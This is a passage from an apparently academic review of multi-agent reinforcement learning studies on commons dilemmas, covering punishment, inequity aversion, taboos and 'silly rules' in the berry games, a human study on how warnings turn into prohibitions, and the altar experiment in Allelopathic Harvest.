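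Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data each method learns from. PPO uses only recent play, so once every agent is greedy, it learns only from greedy play. Deep Q-learning stores older experience and reuses it. Random exploration may matter too. Perolat and colleagues' agents chose at least 10% of their actions at random. One of the eight available actions was a zap, so even at that minimum, about one step in 80 produced a random zap. This would have given the agents chances to rediscover zapping once apples became scarce. PPO has no such minimum, and its agents may stop zapping almost entirely while apples are still plentiful.

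Group size also matters. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, also used PPO, but started with one agent in the orchard and added the others one at a time. They trained for 9,000 episodes at each group size and repeated this with five random seeds. Every run kept the orchard productive with two to four agents, but performance collapsed with five to seven.

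Their explanation is that an agent keeps the whole benefit of an apple it eats but shares the future damage with everyone else. Suppose the group loses six future apples for each one eaten, and all agents would have shared those six equally. An agent in a group of four gains 1 apple and loses 1.5, so it does better to hold back. In a group of seven it loses only about 0.86, so it does better to eat. Small groups can therefore learn restraint without policing.

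These results leave it unclear why PPO failed in Caftory and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used five agents, the size at which Willis and colleagues' groups began to collapse, so the group may have been too large for agents to benefit from restraint. But group size alone cannot explain why deep Q-learning recovered.

Both teams also found ways to restore the orchard without relying on agents to punish one another. Willis and colleagues made each agent keep a share $s$ of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

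$$R'_i = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

With seven agents, the average collective return was 295 when each kept 33% of its reward and 540 when each kept 29%. An agent that kept 29% gave each of the others about 12%, so it still valued its own apple roughly two and a half times as much as anyone else's. Even then, the seven together earned less than one agent could earn alone. Willis and colleagues leave the effect of adding a sanctioning mechanism to future work.

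Caftory and colleagues replaced the game's reward with predictions from a shared network, which they trained on comparisons between whole episodes. When the comparisons favoured efficiency, one version of the network learned to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others, which is close to the rule against taking the last apples. When the comparisons also favoured peace, peace improved without any loss of efficiency. The orchard can therefore be productive with less zapping, but here the designers chose the goal and built it into every agent's reward.

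*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested language models in a related orchard game, and none of the current frontier models fully resolved the dilemma.

### People in a similar game

People have played a very similar game for real money. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, Janssen, Holahan and colleagues (2010) put 165 people into 33 groups of five. Each group shared a 29-by-29 grid on a computer screen and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. Tokens grew back faster where more of them remained. In a four-minute period, a greedy group could collect only slightly more than the 210 tokens present at the start, while a group with ideal timing could collect about 665.

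Every group played six periods. In three of them, the players could neither communicate nor punish. In the other three, they could send text messages before the period began, punish during it, or both. A punishment cost the enforcer one token and took two from the target. Groups that began without either option exhausted the tokens in about 90 seconds.

A statistical analysis of all 198 periods estimated how each condition changed a group's harvest. The starting point was about 298 tokens, and the figures do not subtract tokens lost to punishment:

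| Condition | Estimated change in tokens harvested |
|---|---|
| Players can communicate now | +92 |
| Players can punish now | +4, not statistically significant |
| Extra effect of having both now | +13, not statistically significant |
| Players could communicate in the first three periods | +121 |
| Players could punish in the first three periods | −32 |

People punished each other about three times per period when they could not communicate and twice when they could, but punishment alone did not protect the tokens. Janssen and colleagues think that the targets could not tell what they had done wrong. A player who lost two tokens might have been punished for harvesting too much, moving too fast or picking in the wrong place. Punished players slowed down only in groups that could communicate. Those groups often agreed on a rule, such as waiting a set time before harvesting, and the main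 reason they gave for punishing someone was that the person had broken it. This supports Hadfield and Weingast's view that enforcers need a shared classification of offences.

Punished players also retaliated 13% of the time when they could not communicate and 9% when they could. Players who could not communicate said fear of retaliation was an important reason they did not punish. Punishment may also have undermined agreements. Groups that had used it alongside communication harvested less once both were gone, while groups that had not used it showed no such decline. This evidence is weaker because the groups chose whether to punish, and those with more conflict may have declined anyway.

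The comparison with learning agents has limits. The human players had at most three periods to learn what a punishment meant, while the agents train for thousands of episodes and could learn it through repetition. The fine for human players was also small, at two tokens, and they could punish without chasing anyone.

### Adding envy and guilt to the reward

Hughes and colleagues tried to give agents a motive for punishing that did not depend on taking a rival's food. They changed the beam so that the target lost 50 points and the enforcer lost 1, or nothing if it missed. The target stayed in play, so hitting it no longer gave the enforcer access to its apples. They called this version Harvest and put five agents in it. A bare square with only one apple nearby had a 0.5% chance of regrowth per step, half the original rate, and the chance never rose above 5%.

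The motive came from inequity aversion, an economic theory that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. It assumes that people dislike earning less than others and also, usually to a smaller degree, earning more. Hughes and colleagues describe these two feelings as simple models of envy and guilt. Their agents learn from the reward

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha_i D_i^t - \beta_i G_i^t,$$

where $D_i^t$ averages how far the other agents are ahead of agent $i$, and $G_i^t$ averages how far they are behind it:

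$$D_i^t = \operatorname*{mean}_{j \neq i}\, \max(0,\; e_j^t - e_i^t), \qquad G_i^t = \operatorname*{mean}_{j \neq i}\, \max(0,\; e_i^t - e_j^t).$$

Here $r_i^t$ is what the game pays agent $i$ at step $t$. The other two terms are pseudo-rewards: $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of envy and $\beta_i$ the strength of guilt. Agents rarely eat at the same moment, so the formula compares running totals of recent rewards,

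$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ helps to set how quickly old rewards fade. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, which makes envy a hundred times as strong as guilt.

An example shows why an envious agent gains by punishing. Suppose an offender has stripped a patch and leads the enforcer by 10 points in the running totals, while the other three agents are level with the enforcer. The enforcer then loses $\tfrac{5}{4} \times 10 = 12.5$ points to envy at every step while this gap lasts.

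If the enforcer hits the offender, it loses 1 point from its running total. It then envies the three other agents slightly, which subtracts another $\tfrac{5}{4} \times 3 = 3.75$. The offender falls from 10 points ahead to 39 behind, and guilt about this subtracts only $\tfrac{0.05}{4} \times 39 \approx 0.49$. The enforcer loses about 5.2 points in total instead of 12.5, so it is better off by more than 7 points in the step when the fine lands. With these weights, a fine immediately leaves the enforcer better off whenever the offender leads by more than about 4.25 points.

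Punishing an offender relieves the enforcer's envy even if the offender never changes its behaviour, so ordinary training can teach the enforcer to punish. Any deterrence is an extra benefit. But envy responds to success rather than to offending, so a careful harvester in a rich patch can be punished while an unlucky offender escapes.

Hughes and colleagues showed in a separate two-player game that envious agents will harm a neighbour that has done nothing wrong. The players were in different rooms, and one began with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer player could press a button to remove all the apples its neighbour had not yet eaten. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no food by doing so. In Harvest, envy works as a substitute for a rule mainly because agents that over-harvest tend to pull ahead as they do the damage.

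### Results in Harvest and Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues compared selfish, guilty and envious agents in Harvest and in a second game, Cleanup. Apples in Cleanup grow only if agents remove waste from a body of water some distance from the orchard. Each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns no direct reward, so agents have an incentive to stay near the apples and let others do the work. The beam imposes the same 50-point fine as in Harvest. Collective return in both games includes fines and punishment costs.

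| Agents | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Poor outcome for the group | Poor outcome for the group |
| Guilty, all five | Small improvement | Large collective return, with two agents doing most of the cleaning |
| Envious | Much larger improvement, even with one envious agent in five | No improvement |

One envious agent could make Harvest sustainable by fining the others when they over-harvested. But effective policing did not develop when Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal so that it no longer coincided with over-harvesting.

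Envy failed in Cleanup because a fine can discourage an agent from eating but does little to teach it to clean. Guilt gives clearer guidance there, since an agent that is ahead can quickly narrow the gap by cleaning and letting the others eat. But guilty agents are easy to exploit, so the method works only if most of the group has guilt. In Harvest, the guilt signal changes with every small shift in the pattern of apples, which makes restraint hard to learn.

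Each policing hit also took 51 points out of the collective return, so it had to save more than 51 apples before the group came out ahead. Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost huge amounts to fines. The envious groups ate far more apples than their collective return suggests.

Later comparisons have been less favourable. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in both games. In Harvest, the inequity-averse agents improved quickly and then declined. They ended with a collective return of 0.43 points per step, below the 0.49 of selfish agents, and had eaten nearly all the apples by the end of an episode. In a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, they scored 0.14 against 0.12 for selfish agents, and both agents in a pair learned to clean in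 only two of ten runs.

Inequity aversion may have done so little in Harvest because even selfish agents earned almost equal rewards. Every method Wei and colleagues tested scored at least 0.88 out of 1 for equality, and the selfish agents scored 0.99. If two agents strip an orchard at the same speed, neither gets ahead, so neither incurs a penalty for envy or guilt. However, Wei and colleagues used only one random seed for Harvest, and a pair of agents is a poor test of a method that worked in groups of five. Their own agents, which combined fairness with a direct concern for the other's reward, reached 0.72 in Harvest. These agents tended not to punish free-riders, so their success came from restraint.

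Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) got much worse results in a larger test. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, they trained seven inequity-averse agents with PPO in Commons Harvest, using the same fine and punishment cost as Hughes and colleagues. The collective return, including fines and punishment costs, averaged −1,935 per episode over eight seeds. A group that ate nothing would get about the same return from 38 hits. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

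The earlier worked example suggests how such a feud could start. The fine left the offender about 40 points behind everyone else. A selfish offender has no reason to care about that gap. If the offender is also envious, with the same weights, the gap lowers its reward by almost 200 points per step, and it can reduce this loss by fining any of the other agents. One envious agent among four selfish ones can police the others, but when everyone is envious, each fine gives its target a motive to fine agents that may have done nothing wrong.

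### The need to see other agents' rewards

Envy and guilt both require an agent to know how well the others are doing. Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the running total of every other agent's rewards at each step. Their agents still learn separate policies, but with information that an ordinary independent learner lacks. Outside a simulation, an agent can often see what others do without knowing how much reward they get from it.

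Mohamed and colleagues tried to remove this requirement. Each of their agents learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same prediction to the others to estimate what it would have earned in their place. During training, each agent still receives the others' observations and actions, and the method works best when all agents value the same things.

In Clean Up, another version of the cleaning game, inequity-averse agents did better with estimated rewards than with true ones. An agent that has just eaten appears far better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. With true rewards and strong guilt, agents stopped eating altogether. Mohamed and colleagues corrected the comparison by adding an estimate of each agent's future earnings. Each of the five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth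 of the cleaning. Their collective return was about 12% below that of the most productive group, in which the poorest agent earned nothing.

In Commons Harvest, the estimates prevented the feud but did not produce policing. Mohamed and colleagues' tuning selected a weaker form of envy for these agents, so they had little reason to fire and kept harvesting. Agents with a purely benevolent preference did better, earning twice the collective return of selfish PPO agents and eating their apples four times as late in the episode on average.

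The correction for future earnings also depended on agents seeing the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to 15 by 15 squares, as in many foraging games, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. The agents estimated current rewards as accurately as before, but they now based their forecasts on views of different parts of the map, so they reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

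## A taboo on poisonous berries, with a bounty for punishers

An envious agent punishes whoever is ahead, which is at best a rough guide to who has done harm. In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, the environment instead decides which berries are forbidden, marks any agent that eats one and gives a bounty to whoever punishes that agent. Agents learned to enforce a taboo on a poisonous berry and then to obey it. More surprisingly, for part of their training, groups earned more when the environment also forbade a harmless berry.

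The experiment went through three versions. In the 2020 version, Köster and colleagues emphasised that silly rules, their name for pointless ones, help agents learn stable enforcement. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added tests of single agents and a new explanation, that the extra taboo gives agents practice at punishing. In the 2022 journal version, they kept this explanation and discussed at more length where a reward for punishing might come from.

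### The incentives in numbers

With a punishment cost of 20 points, a bounty of $b$ and a share $m$ of hits landing on marked agents, the average hit is worth

$$mb - 20$$

points to the enforcer. This is positive when $m > 20/b$, which gives the threshold of 57% for the actual bounty of 35. A bounty of 25 would raise the threshold to 80%. At 20 or less, even a perfectly accurate enforcer would gain nothing.

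A correct hit earns a net 15 points, but the enforcer has to catch the offender first. If it normally eats a 4-point berry every five steps, it gains from a chase only if the chase takes less than about 19 steps. A poisoned agent earns only 1 point per berry, so if it eats at the same rate, it gains from any chase shorter than 75 steps. Poisoned agents can therefore gain the most from policing, and long chases become less attractive as a group learns to avoid the poison.

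An agent that eats a forbidden berry gains 4 points and risks losing 35, so the expected fine outweighs the gain once the chance of punishment exceeds 4 in 35, or about 11%. The real threshold is lower because berries are plentiful, so an agent that skips a forbidden one soon finds one it can eat safely. If the detour takes a single step, the agent loses 0.8 points, and a 2.3% chance of a fine is enough to make the detour worthwhile. Even occasional punishment can therefore give agents a reason to comply, provided they can tell what the fine was for.

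Poisoned agents get 3 fewer points from each berry they eat. A correct punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, which the group recovers if the punishment prevents this 3-point loss on about seven berries. A misdirected punishment lowers the total by 55 points, enough to cancel the benefit of preventing the loss on 18 berries.

The enforcer gains nothing from deterring others, because the poison harms only the agent that eats it. It even loses a source of bounties when an offender stops breaking the taboo. Enforcers in Foraging, by contrast, would benefit from deterrence but receive no reward for punishing.

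### Why agents do not learn from the poison itself

An agent loses far more points from the poison than from a fine. Suppose an agent eats the poisonous berry at step 100 of an episode and keeps eating a berry every five steps. The poison takes effect at step 200, and over the remaining 800 steps the agent loses 3 points on each of 160 berries, or 480 points in all. Even with the discount factor of 0.99, the loss is equivalent to about 22 points when the agent eats the poisonous berry, more than five times what it gains from eating it.

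In groups without a taboo, agents spent as much time poisoned at the end of training as at the start. They struggled with credit assignment, which is working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss. An agent that eats every five steps has eaten about 20 other berries by the time the poison acts, and it sees no sign on the screen that it has been poisoned. A second poisonous berry also appears to do no further harm, so an agent that eats several in an episode gets misleading evidence about how harmful each one is.

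Part of the difficulty may come from the training method. Each network learns from stretches of 100 steps, the same length as the poison's delay, so a berry and its effect never fall within the same stretch. The agent can connect them only through its own forecasts of reward after the stretch ends. Training on longer stretches might make the poison easier to learn about, and a taboo would then help less.

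A fine helps because it can arrive much sooner than the poison's effects. It can also come late, because the mark stays until another agent punishes the offender, and an unskilled group may take a long time to do so. Köster and colleagues deliberately hid the mark from the offender, because seeing its own colour change would immediately reveal which berry was responsible.

### Groups with no taboo, one taboo and two taboos

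Each population trained under one of three sets of rules. The collective return in this comparison includes fines, punishment costs and bounties.

| Taboo | Populations | Poisonous berry | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Agents did not learn to avoid it | Lowest after the initial phase of learning |
| Poisonous berry | 15 | Agents learned to avoid it | Higher than with no taboo |
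| Poisonous berry and one harmless berry | 15 | Agents learned to avoid it faster and more fully | Highest in the middle of training |

The first two rows suggest that policing was worthwhile in this game. Groups with a taboo on the poisonous berries spent points on punishment but still ended up with more points than groups without one.

To compare one taboo with two, Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods of about 100 million steps per agent. Groups with two taboos had a significantly higher collective return in three of these periods. With 28 degrees of freedom, the $t$ statistic was 3.94 in the fourth period, 3.26 in the fifth and 2.43 in the sixth, and the matching $p$-values were 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022. Running ten tests makes a chance difference more likely, so the usual threshold of 0.05 has to be lowered to 0.005. The differences in the fourth and fifth periods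 meet this stricter threshold, but the one in the sixth does not. The 2021 draft numbers the periods differently but gives the same three test statistics, so the underlying result did not change.

With 15 populations on each side, a $t$ of 3.94 corresponds to a large gap of about 1.4 standard deviations between populations. By late training, groups with two taboos were no longer significantly richer, although they avoided the poison better throughout. The 2021 draft suggests two possible reasons. Maintaining a rule with no material purpose lowers a group's returns, and agents may have avoided forbidden berries in clumsy ways, such as moving more slowly in general. Köster and colleagues say that such drawbacks weigh strongly against the usefulness of pointless rules in the real world.

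### Enforcement comes before compliance

Agents in all three conditions began by zapping at random and first learned to stop hitting unmarked agents. This alone raised the collective return, since each of those hits had reduced it by 55 points. Misdirected punishment fell fastest in groups with no taboo, where zapping never earned a bounty.

In groups with a taboo, correct punishment then rose. The agents had learned to recognise a mark, approach the offender and hit it. Correct punishment later peaked, and as it declined, agents also ate fewer forbidden berries.

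Agents came to eat fewer forbidden berries, which shows that they had begun to obey the rule. They also spent less and less time marked throughout training, but that could have happened without any compliance. If enforcers catch offenders sooner, each mark lasts a shorter time even when agents offend as often as before.

A second taboo made the sequence more pronounced. Groups with two forbidden colours at first ate more forbidden berries and punished more often than groups with one. Both numbers then fell faster and were lower late in training, even though agents had twice as many colours to avoid.

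### How the settings of the game could matter

Under the rules of the game, the value of a taboo probably depends on how long the poison takes to act. If the poison acts almost at once, agents may learn to avoid it without help, so a taboo adds little. If it acts after 900 steps, it can affect at most the last 100 steps of the episode, so a taboo can prevent little harm. A taboo should be most valuable at delays in between, which are too long for agents to learn from but short enough for the poison to do serious damage.

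The number of berry types affects how often agents offend by accident. If all colours are equally common, an agent that eats at random picks a forbidden berry once in 24 meals with one taboo and once in 12 with two. Halving the number of colours would raise the rate of offences as much as adding the second taboo. A larger group would bring more potential witnesses, but also more competition for each bounty, because the first enforcer to hit an offender removes the mark.

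### Silly rules as a source of information

The idea that pointless rules could be useful predates the berry game. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule important if one agent's obedience directly benefits another, and silly if it does not. The taboo on the poisonous berry would be silly by this definition, since only the eater benefits from obeying it. Köster and colleagues call a rule silly only if it has no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

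Silly rules can matter a great deal to the people who follow them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite research on the Awá of Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man made unusually long arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mocked him.

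Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain the value of such rules with a model in which people decide whether to stay in a group. Members meet in pairs, and a random rule from the group's set applies to each meeting. One member is the potential victim of an offence and the other is a bystander. If the bystander is a punisher, the would-be offender obeys the rule. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 point otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim's score does not change either way. Signalling that they will punish slightly lowers punishers' own scores.

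Membership is worthwhile, signalling costs aside, only if more than half the members are punishers, and nobody knows the true share. Members learn it by watching bystanders. With an initial belief of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, a member who has seen $p$ punishers and $n$ non-punishers estimates the share as

$$\frac{\alpha + p}{\alpha + \beta + p + n}.$$

In a settled group, the belief starts at 30 to 20, an estimate of 60%, and a member has to see more than ten non-punishers in a row before the estimate falls below half. After a shock to confidence, the belief starts at 1.2 to 0.8. The estimate is still 60%, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 40%. A few unlucky meetings can therefore make members leave a group that is worth staying in, and in this model they never come back.

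Silly rules let members gather evidence about whether others punish without risking the loss of a point. If nine rules in ten are silly, a member sees about nine harmless meetings for every important one, and each shows whether another bystander punishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 in which 60% were punishers but members had lost confidence that others would punish. When signalling lowered members' scores only slightly, about 75% of the groups with this many silly rules lasted until each member could expect to have had 250 important meetings, and these surviving groups had 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

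Silly rules also helped members leave a failing group. When only 40% of members were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, which saved their members from further losses.

The benefit depended on members being uncertain and on signals using up few points. When members were already confident in their estimate, silly rules gave them no useful information and made groups more likely to shrink or collapse. Suppose a punisher loses 0.02 points with each signal and 95% of rules are silly. It may then send about 20 signals, losing 0.4 points, for each important meeting. With 60% punishers, that meeting brings it only 0.1 points on average, since it is the victim only half the time.

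### Silly rules as practice

Members in that model already know how to punish, and each is permanently either a punisher or a non-punisher, whereas agents in the berry game have to learn how. Köster and colleagues argue that a taboo on a harmless berry helps them learn by producing more offences, which gives them more chances to practise chasing and zapping offenders. The skill works equally well against agents that ate poisonous berries. As agents get better at enforcement, they punish more quickly and reliably, which makes it easier for others to connect the fine with the berry.

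A rough calculation shows how much a second taboo can matter at the start. Suppose all 24 colours are equally common, agents eat at random and nobody has punished anyone yet. With one forbidden colour, an agent has to eat about 20 berries before its chance of carrying a mark reaches 57%, the level at which even indiscriminate zapping gains more reward than it loses on average. With two forbidden colours, it has to eat about 10. Untrained agents that zap at random therefore hit marked agents earlier in each episode and more often, so they learn sooner that zapping marked agents brings a reward.

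This explanation only makes sense if punishing takes skill. In most models from game theory, a player chooses to punish and the punishment happens, so an extra rule offers nothing to practise. In their summary for DeepMind, the company where the experiment took place, Köster and colleagues say the result is possible only because their simulation models learning. The explanation would not apply to Foraging, where an enforcer can fine any agent within view and so would not benefit from practice at chasing and aiming.

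### Evidence for the practice explanation

The 2021 and 2022 versions test the explanation by taking agents out of the group. At 20 points during training, Köster and colleagues placed a copy of each agent in a room that was empty except for one object and recorded how long the copy took to eat or zap the object, up to 30 steps. The object was the poisonous berry, the harmless berry that some groups forbade, one of four ordinary berries or a marked agent. The copies did not learn during the tests, and each test ran 20 times.

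Agents from groups with two taboos zapped the marked agent more readily than agents from groups with one, and avoided the poisonous berry more. The room contained no other agents, so the difference must come from what each agent had learned rather than from how its companions behaved at the time. Because the tests did not include an unmarked agent, they cannot show whether agents had become better at picking out offenders or just more willing to zap anyone.

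If practice matters, populations that punish more early on should also avoid the poison better later. Köster and colleagues compared punishment during the first fifth of training with exposure to poison during the second fifth, both in the full game and in the empty room:

| Correlation across 15 populations | One taboo | Two taboos |
|---|---|---|
| More punishment early, more time poisoned later (full game) | −0.79 ($p = 0.0004$) | −0.39 ($p = 0.15$) |
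| Readier to zap a marked agent early, readier to eat poison later (empty room) | −0.86 ($p < 0.0001$) | −0.46 ($p = 0.085$) |

The link is strong with one taboo but not statistically significant with two, which is the condition the explanation is meant to account for. The 2021 draft reported a slightly stronger correlation of −0.5 ($p = 0.057$) for two taboos in the full game. Köster and colleagues point out that all populations with two taboos punished a lot early and were seldom poisoned later. When populations differ so little, a real link is hard to detect. This is plausible, but it means the main support for the explanation comes from comparing the two conditions rather than from differences among the populations with two taboos.

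Even the strong correlations have other possible explanations. A population whose networks happen to learn quickly would pick up both enforcement and compliance sooner, without one causing the other. The amount of early punishment depends on how often agents offend as well as how skilled the enforcers are.

The argument also assumes that compliance does not transfer between rules. Köster and colleagues give good reasons for this, noting that an agent has to recognise each forbidden berry separately, but their three conditions do not test it. Fines for eating the harmless berry might teach a network to pay closer attention to colour, which would help it learn to avoid the poison too. Two further conditions could help separate this explanation from theirs. In one, the environment would mark some agents at random, which would give enforcers extra practice without teaching anyone to avoid a second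 colour. In the other, agents would learn to punish violations of the harmless taboo before the poisonous berry appeared.

Later researchers have sometimes claimed more for silly rules than this evidence supports. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, call them "essential to the stability of the normative system". In the berry game, their benefit fades during training, and in the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, it disappears when signaling reduces agents' rewards too much. Researchers also use arbitrary rules because language models cannot guess them from what they already know, a reason that does not depend on any such benefit. *NormGym* (2026) includes 50 such rules.

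### What the environment supplies

The main objection to the experiment is that much of the policing is built into the environment. Its rules determine which berries are forbidden, mark every offender and give a net reward for each correct punishment. The agents only have to learn that hitting a marked agent earns reward. This is difficult for a network that starts with only pixels and elementary moves, but enforcers who receive no bounty fail because they have to give up reward to punish, which is a different problem.

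Köster and colleagues accept much of this. They write that they have not shown that punishment will evolve, because they gave the agents the classification and a "hefty reward" for acting on it. They claim that when more rules give agents more chances to practise, the agents learn more quickly that punishing is rewarded. They also present the bounty as a stand-in for rewards that people may get from punishing, whether from others or from their own satisfaction.

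Köster and colleagues suggest several ways in which rewards for punishing could have arisen. Victims may have rewarded people who helped them retaliate. Groups of punishers may have signalled their willingness to act and punished only when enough others would join in. Or, as Henrich and Boyd proposed, punishment for shirkers may have combined with a slight tendency to copy others. Köster and colleagues also expect that if their environment marked agents that failed to punish an offence, others would learn to punish them too. They probably would if they received the same bounty, but the reward would again come from the environment.

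The reply makes a more modest claim, which fits the evidence, but leaves open how much of the result would hold with a smaller bounty. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment, no population learned to punish when the bounty was less than what an agent lost by punishing. None of the three conditions in the berry game tests a bounty that small. Without a bounty, a harmless taboo would give agents more opportunities to lose 20 points by punishing, so they might learn even faster not to punish.

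One later experiment keeps the bounty but adds an altar that shows which berry is approved. In another, agents learn the rule by seeing which agents the group punishes.

### How a warning can turn into a prohibition

The experiment also does not explain where the taboo comes from. Köster and colleagues say that higher payoffs in groups with silly rules are not enough to show that such rules evolved because of those payoffs. Silly rules may instead serve as low-effort signals of group membership, or survive because people cannot tell which of their inherited customs matter. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) adds that some arbitrary religious rules about food or hygiene may have lasted because they happened to protect people from disease.

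A study with human participants demonstrates another route, which starts from a known danger. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, asked whether advice turns into a rule as people pass it on. They expected two small biases to combine. Teachers tend to shorten "don't eat the berries because they are poisonous" to "don't eat the berries" for brevity, and learners who hear only the short version may take it for a prohibition.

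Participants read about an island with two kinds of creature, Hibbles and Glerks. In one version, they learned that purple berries were poisonous to Glerks. They then imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child about the island. The next generation of participants read one of these messages instead of the original text and wrote their own, and this continued for four generations. Everyone also rated statements such as "It is forbidden for Glerks to eat purple berries" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Four other versions replaced the berries with dangerous rivers, trees, bushes or caves.

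Across the five versions, with 1,859 participants analyzed, messages increasingly gave the instruction without the reason. The average rating for "forbidden" rose from 3.48 among people who had read only the original text to 4.32 in the fourth generation, and the rating for "punished" rose from 3.21 to 3.82. The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so people moved from slight disagreement to agreement, though only just for punishment. They still regarded the actions as unsafe.

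Four further studies changed one part of the design at a time, using the berries:

- When the original text said only that Glerks found the berries "icky", a prohibition still emerged. People also came to believe in a danger that nobody had mentioned: the average rating for "unsafe" rose from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth.
- When the berries were poisonous only to Hibbles, many Glerk parents still ended up forbidding them to their own children. The share of messages that simply told Glerks not to eat them rose from 9% to 44%.
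- When the text began with a prohibition and no reason, the prohibition lasted, although some people added a danger to explain it.
- When participants addressed a newcomer instead of a child, ratings for prohibition and punishment rose again, but ratings for whether the action was allowed did not change significantly.

The study with the Hibbles comes closest to the harmless taboo in the berry game. The berries posed no danger to Glerks, yet over the generations people came closer to agreeing that Glerks had a rule against eating them and that Glerks punished anyone who broke it. The belief in punishment remained weak. Its average rating started at 1.48 and rose by about 0.48 per generation, so it would still be below the midpoint of the scale in the fourth generation. Still, sensible advice meant for others had begun to turn into a silly rule. Partington and colleagues thus offer a possible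 explanation of how both kinds of taboo could arise without the environment signaling what is taboo. The same process could lead to the situation Köster and colleagues assume, in which a group cannot tell its important rules from its silly ones.

The study was limited to English-speaking adults in the United States, each of whom received a single message from a stranger. Real learners can ask for reasons, hear conflicting advice or see what happens to someone who eats the berries. Participants also only rated how likely punishment was and never had to give up anything to punish an offender. So although the study offers a source for the rule, it doesn't explain where the bounty for punishers would come from.

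## A visible sign that says which berry is approved

In the berry game of Köster and colleagues, the environment never showed which colours were forbidden, so agents could discover the taboo only through marks, fines and bounties. In *Altared Environments*, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues (2024) kept the bounty but added an altar, a patch of ground that shows which colour of berry the group should plant. The altar was meant to serve as the public classification in Hadfield and Weingast's account. A group with the altar did better than a group with the same rule and no altar, but it is much less clear whether this was because agents read the altar.

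### Allelopathic Harvest

The experiment uses a version of Allelopathic Harvest. Köster, McKee and colleagues used this game to study how groups settle on a convention in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020). Their version has 24 agents and berries in five colours. Trivedi and colleagues use 16 agents and three colours, the same numbers as in the version from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which describes a suite of test games.

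All berries start unripe, with equal numbers of red, green and blue. Agents can eat only ripe ones, and a berry becomes unripe again after an agent eats it. Each agent has a favourite colour that earns it 2 points per berry, while the other colours earn it 1. Agents can also fire a planting beam that changes the colour of an unripe berry. Planting earns nothing and takes time away from foraging.

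Berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour. In the Melting Pot version, an unripe berry ripens at each step with probability

$$p = 5 \times 10^{-6}\, b,$$

where $b$ is the number of berries of its colour on the whole map. Vinitsky and colleagues used a map with 384 berry positions. With 128 berries of each colour, a berry takes about 1,560 steps to ripen on average. If all 384 are the same colour, which is called a monoculture, it takes about 520. While nearly all berries are unripe, the whole field produces about

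$$5 \times 10^{-6}\,(b_{\text{red}}^2 + b_{\text{green}}^2 + b_{\text{blue}}^2)$$

ripe berries per step. Over 2,000 steps, that gives each of 16 agents about 31 berries from the even mix and 92 from a monoculture. An agent that prefers green would therefore earn about 92 points in an all-red field. In the mixed field it would earn only about 61, even if every berry it ate was green. Every agent gains from a monoculture of any colour, although each would rather have its own. (Trivedi and colleagues describe the ripening rate as proportional to the share of the most common colour, which gives the same threefold difference.)

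No single agent gains much by planting. In the even mix, turning one green berry red adds only 0.02 ripe berries to the whole group's supply over 2,000 steps. Near the end, when the field has 380 red berries, 2 green and 2 blue, turning a green berry red adds about 3.8 ripe berries over the next 1,000 steps, but the planter's equal share is less than a quarter of a berry. Köster, McKee and colleagues call the first case the start-up problem and the second the free-rider problem. An agent that eats from a field others have planted is a first-order free-rider.

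The agents overcame both problems without a posted rule or a bounty. Groups of independent learners established conventions and switched between them, and agents sometimes planted berries of a colour other than their favourite when the group needed it.

### The altar and the three conditions

The altar covers 3 by 3 squares in the centre of the map and shows a red berry. Each agent's observation includes a memory slot, which starts empty. When the agent steps onto the altar, the slot fills with what the altar shows. At the start of training, agents have not yet learned any connection between the slot's contents and their rewards.

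Each agent also takes on the colour of the berry it last planted. After eating, it turns grey with some probability and stays grey until it plants again. Under the red rule, any green, blue or grey agent counts as an offender. The rule requires agents to plant red berries, whereas the taboos in the earlier berry game forbade eating certain berries. An agent that eats only red berries can therefore become an offender if it doesn't plant afterwards.

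Eight of the 16 agents preferred red berries and eight preferred green. Trivedi and colleagues trained them under three conditions:

| | Free sanctioning | Hidden rule | Altar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved colour | None | Red, not displayed | Red, displayed on the altar |
| Fine for the agent that is hit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Enforcer's net reward for hitting a green, blue or grey agent | 0 | +10 | +10 |
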